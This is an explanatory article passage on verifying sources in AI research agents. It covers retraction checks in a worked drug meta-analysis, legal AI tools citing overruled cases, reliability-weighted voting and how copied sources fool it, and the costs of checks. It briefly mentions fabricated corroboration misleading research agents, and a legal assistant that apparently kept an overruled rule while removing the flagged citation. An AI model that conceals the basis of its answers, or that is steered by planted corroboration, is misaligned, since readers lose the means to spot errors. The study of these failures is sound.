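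The retraction register lists no change for the meta-analysis. An agent that checked only that entry would repeat the meta-analysis's conclusion, but this agent also looks up the three trials. A journal retracted trial A in 2024 because the hospital had no records for many of the patients. The register has an entry for trial B with no change listed, but no record of trial C, which appeared in a small journal that does not use DOIs.

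The agent has to read the retraction notice as well as find it. If the journal had withdrawn trial A over a dispute about authorship, the results might still be sound. Here some of the patients may not exist, so the agent removes the trial and pools the other two again with the usual formula:

log of pooled relative risk = Σ *wᵢ* ln(*RRᵢ*) / Σ *wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = 1 / (standard error of ln *RRᵢ*)².

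| Evidence | Relative risk of another stone | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trial A (retracted) | 0.65 | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| Trial B | 0.85 | 0.64 to 1.13 |
| Trial C | 0.90 | 0.66 to 1.23 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.66 to 0.92 |
| B and C | 0.87 | 0.71 to 1.08 |

Trial A carried 38 percent of the weight. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 untreated patients get another stone within two years, and that patients would care about a difference of 10 per 1,000. With all three trials, the drug prevents an estimated 44 stones per 1,000 patients (range 16 to 68). If there are no other problems, the evidence is high certainty under GRADE. Without trial A, the best estimate is 26 fewer stones per 1,000, with a range from 58 fewer to 16 more. Because that range includes both an important benefit and an important harm, the grade falls two levels to low, and the agent has to write that calrovan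 *may* help.

The agreement among the three sources adds little evidence because the hospital's page and the news article both cite the meta-analysis. The agent therefore counts the three as one origin. It counts Trials B and C separately because they have different registration numbers and took place in different hospitals.

Before stopping, the agent looks for newer trials and reviews and finds none. It still doesn't know whether trial C stands, so it checks whether the answer would change without it. Trial B alone gives 30 fewer stones per 1,000, with a range from 72 fewer to 26 more, which would still be low certainty. The agent can stop because trial C's status cannot change the answer.

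The patient reads that calrovan may reduce the chance of another stone, and that the main review reported a clearer benefit before a journal retracted one of the trials it included. The remaining details are in the log. A human reviewer would probably also look into other trials by the team behind trial A.

### Citators inside legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, already had citators when they added AI assistants in 2023 and 2024. A Thomson Reuters official promised "checks and balances that ensure our answers are grounded in good law." In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the assistants in spring 2024 with 202 questions they had publicly registered beforehand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

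| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without search. The questions were deliberately hard, and about a third of them depended on a particular court or date, so the rates do not represent a lawyer's everyday work. The products have also changed since. The study is now more useful for showing how tools with access to a citator still relied on bad law.

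In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer linked to a different decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes *Casey* and had not itself been overturned. A citator check on the linked case would have found nothing wrong, just as the meta-analysis of calrovan had a clean record of its own. In another answer, Lexis+ AI presented the California decision *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the case that had overruled it as support.

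Westlaw's assistant sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the sentence first, then added citations and left out any case with a red flag in KeyCite, Westlaw's citator. If so, the check made the answer worse by removing the reader's best clue to the error while leaving the bad rule in place. An agent can avoid this by checking each case before drafting and, if a case fails, deleting the sentence that relies on it along with the citation.

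Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a later comparison, found smaller differences between products. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to about 200 research questions without knowing who or what had written each answer. The answers were collected in July 2025 from ChatGPT, three specialized legal tools and practicing lawyers who could not use generative AI. ChatGPT and the legal tools both averaged 80 percent for accuracy. The legal tools scored six points higher for citing relevant and valid authority, and scored lower than ChatGPT only on questions that needed the latest information. Overall, the AI products scored 74 to 78 percent and the lawyers scored 69 percent.

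These results are good evidence that a general chatbot with web search can answer such questions, and some evidence that a legal database improves the citations. They provide little evidence about citators, because the score for authority mixes relevance with validity. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a Vals AI customer. *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part. The comparison therefore can't show whether their assistants had improved.

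Bad law was still a problem in late 2026. Hicks describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that relied on decisions a court had set aside. In part of the test, the models could search CourtListener, which helps a model find real cases but doesn't by itself show which ones are still good law.

Filevine, which criticized the older citators in its letter, now sells its own. Ambrogi (2026), in *Filevine Takes On Shepard’s and KeyCite*, explains that when a lawyer highlights a passage in an opinion, the software shows whether later courts have undercut that holding. This could help with cases like *Mulhall*, which lost its force on only one point, and with overrulings that never name the earlier case. It also replaces an editor's recorded label with a judgment that a model makes anew for each query. Filevine's chief executive told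 Ambrogi that the tool performs at least as well as the leading citators, but a company's claim about its own product is weak evidence.

Filevine's product manager looked up one case, *Freedom Mortgage v. Engel*, in both Westlaw and Lexis. Westlaw listed 28 decisions that treated it negatively and Lexis listed 13, with an overlap of about 41 percent. If that is a percentage of all the decisions found by either service, 12 appeared in both. An agent that had checked only Lexis would then have found 16 more by adding Westlaw, while one that had checked only Westlaw would have found one more by adding Lexis. This is a single case chosen by a competitor, so it can't show which service is generally more complete.

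*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that experienced public defenders in New Jersey put 100 questions to NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions from a set of documents, and found problems in 66 percent of the answers. The state's public defender office also considered a search of all state and federal decisions, but judged it too unreliable without information on which ones were still good law.

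The defenders' office settled on a search of 2,896 of its own appellate briefs, along with internal documents and public directives that include alerts about overturned cases. A model summarizes what the search finds but does not write new arguments. When the defenders rated passages, they judged 66 percent to be relevant. The design makes good use of the office's past work, because colleagues had already chosen the cases and argued from them. But some of the briefs are 25 years old and may cite cases that courts have since overruled, so the alerts have to be complete.

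### Votes weighted by reliability

When no register covers a claim, an agent can compare what several sources report. A simple majority vote treats them all alike. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, give more weight to sources that have been right before. Their system, RA-RAG, has a model answer the question separately from each source and then chooses

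the answer *u* with the largest Σ *vᵢ*, summed over the sources *i* that give *u*,

where *vᵢ* is the weight of source *i*.

In one of their examples, the question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would start. Two sources answered November 2018, one answered November 2017, and the rest had no answer. A majority vote picks 2018, which is wrong. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the two sources at 0.26 and 0.32, and that of the third at 0.89. Using those figures as weights, 2017 wins by 0.89 to 0.58. (The full method also rescales them, with the same result.)

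The system estimates each source's reliability without an answer key. It puts the same test questions to every source, starts with equal weights, and treats the answer with the most total weight as correct for each question. It then scores each source by how often it gave those answers, uses the scores as new weights, and repeats the process until the weights settle. This works if the sources tend to make different mistakes, because accurate sources then agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do.

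Copying breaks that assumption. Suppose two independent sites each answer 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, while three other sites copy a single article feed that is right half the time. The copies always agree, so they win every vote by at least three to two. RA-RAG's procedure would rate each copy 100 percent reliable and each independent site 50 percent, because the independent sites would match the copies only half the time, by chance. Further rounds would not correct this, since the copies would start the second round with even more weight.

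Counting origins first corrects the ranking in the example. If the three copies share one vote, each independent site agrees with the majority 84 percent of the time and the feed only 66 percent, although their true accuracies are 80 and 50 percent. Finding out that the sites copy each other is harder, and requires checking dates, links and shared wording, and sometimes making a phone call. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which fabricated corroboration made agents worse at recognizing suspicious evidence.

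Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on real people. They estimated that 17.5 percent of one politician's claims were true, close to the 16.5 percent from PolitiFact's verdicts. The comparison covers only claims that PolitiFact chose to check, and the estimates rely on news coverage of the same claims. Hwang and colleagues say the method is hard to apply to specialized topics, where few sources exist to compare, and would not detect that someone had just hacked a reliable account.

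### Tools and training

Developers can also train a model to judge sources for itself. Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution, published in January 2026, that describes how the model should act. The constitution says that Claude might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and should be appropriately skeptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites.

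This advice is sensible and close to what a fact-checker would say, but it is hardest to follow when a source's reputation is misleading. An official status record looks trustworthy even when an entry is missing, and the evidence of the gap may be no clearer than two similar abstracts. The false trade review in *DRNoise* did not look like an unreliable website. In both cases the model also needs a reason to look further, which a procedure can provide whether or not the source seems suspicious.

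It is uncertain how far training on source checking would carry over from one kind of document to another, but a result from ethics training is encouraging. In "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like the test improved test scores but did not help on separate audits. This suggests that developers should explain why a retraction matters and use varied examples, rather than drill a model on one retraction database.

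Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic in "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Neither piece is about checking sources. To test this directly, researchers could train a model to check whether medical papers have been retracted, then see if it also checks whether statutes have been repealed.

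Studies of source checking show that training can help with a known problem. Yang and colleagues halved deference in a small search agent by training it, although the agent still answered few questions correctly. But training can't cover papers retracted after it ends, so an agent has to look up recent retractions.

A lookup can return a retraction notice, but the model still has to identify the retracted trial as one its main source relies on, and then revise its conclusion. Training is better suited to habits such as reporting a conflict instead of silently choosing a side, and keeping an answer's wording as cautious as the evidence grade warrants. When a developer could use either method for a check, a lookup is usually better because someone can inspect its result.

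### Costs, false alarms and the upkeep of records

Lookups cost little, but each judgment needs a call to a model. Hwang and colleagues found that consulting all 1,000 sources in a test cost 9.6 cents per question on GPT-4o-mini. Consulting them in order of reliability, starting with the most reliable, and stopping at the fourth with relevant information cost less than a tenth of a cent. Accuracy fell only from 78.0 to 76.8 percent.

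The time a check takes can matter more than the money it costs. Hagar's system took two to three hours per run on a laptop, which a journalist with a leaked archive might accept but which would be too long for a patient with a question. An agent could run the lookups on every source and save the slower checks for claims that would change its answer, as it did with trial C.

More checks do not always make the result more reliable. In Hagar's system, a judge model screened each partial report before another step merged them. Errors the judge missed went into the final report unchanged, and in one run the merging step added two severe fabrications and an invalid citation. The checks on claims and citations therefore have to run again on the finished text.

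False alarms also take time to read. At the rates Verma measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash on court opinions, a report with 50 valid citations would get six false warnings with the ordinary prompt and 18 with the strict one. After dismissing 18 warnings, a reader may not look closely at the next. The program could reduce the burden by showing lookup failures first and grouping the model's warnings separately, each with the passage in question.

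All of this depends on records that somebody keeps up to date. The body that issues a document is usually the best one to record its replacement because it knows first, as with internet standards. But a journal may be slow to admit a mistake, and a court that overrules a case does not mark the old opinion. In those cases, somebody else has to link the old document to whatever corrects or overrules it.

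In law, commercial publishers have done that work for subscribers, which leaves out many of the people who most need it. According to Hicks, most of the court decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer.

Free Law Project is building a citator that anyone can use. Its first experiment tested whether AI could recognize when one Supreme Court opinion overrules another (Free Law Project, 2025). The experiment used an official list of 149 overruled opinions and a random sample of others, for about 1,000 in all. By November 2026 the citator was still not ready, and the group was testing it against a collection of good and bad law that more than 80 volunteer experts had helped build.

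AI companies have reason to help pay for this work. Harvey's product for researching American cases, for instance, draws on more than nine million opinions from CourtListener, according to Harvey's *US Case Law*. Companies could also report the gaps their agents find. An editor should review any report that two documents conflict before the record is changed, because a model's mistaken inference would otherwise become the official status that the next agent looks up.
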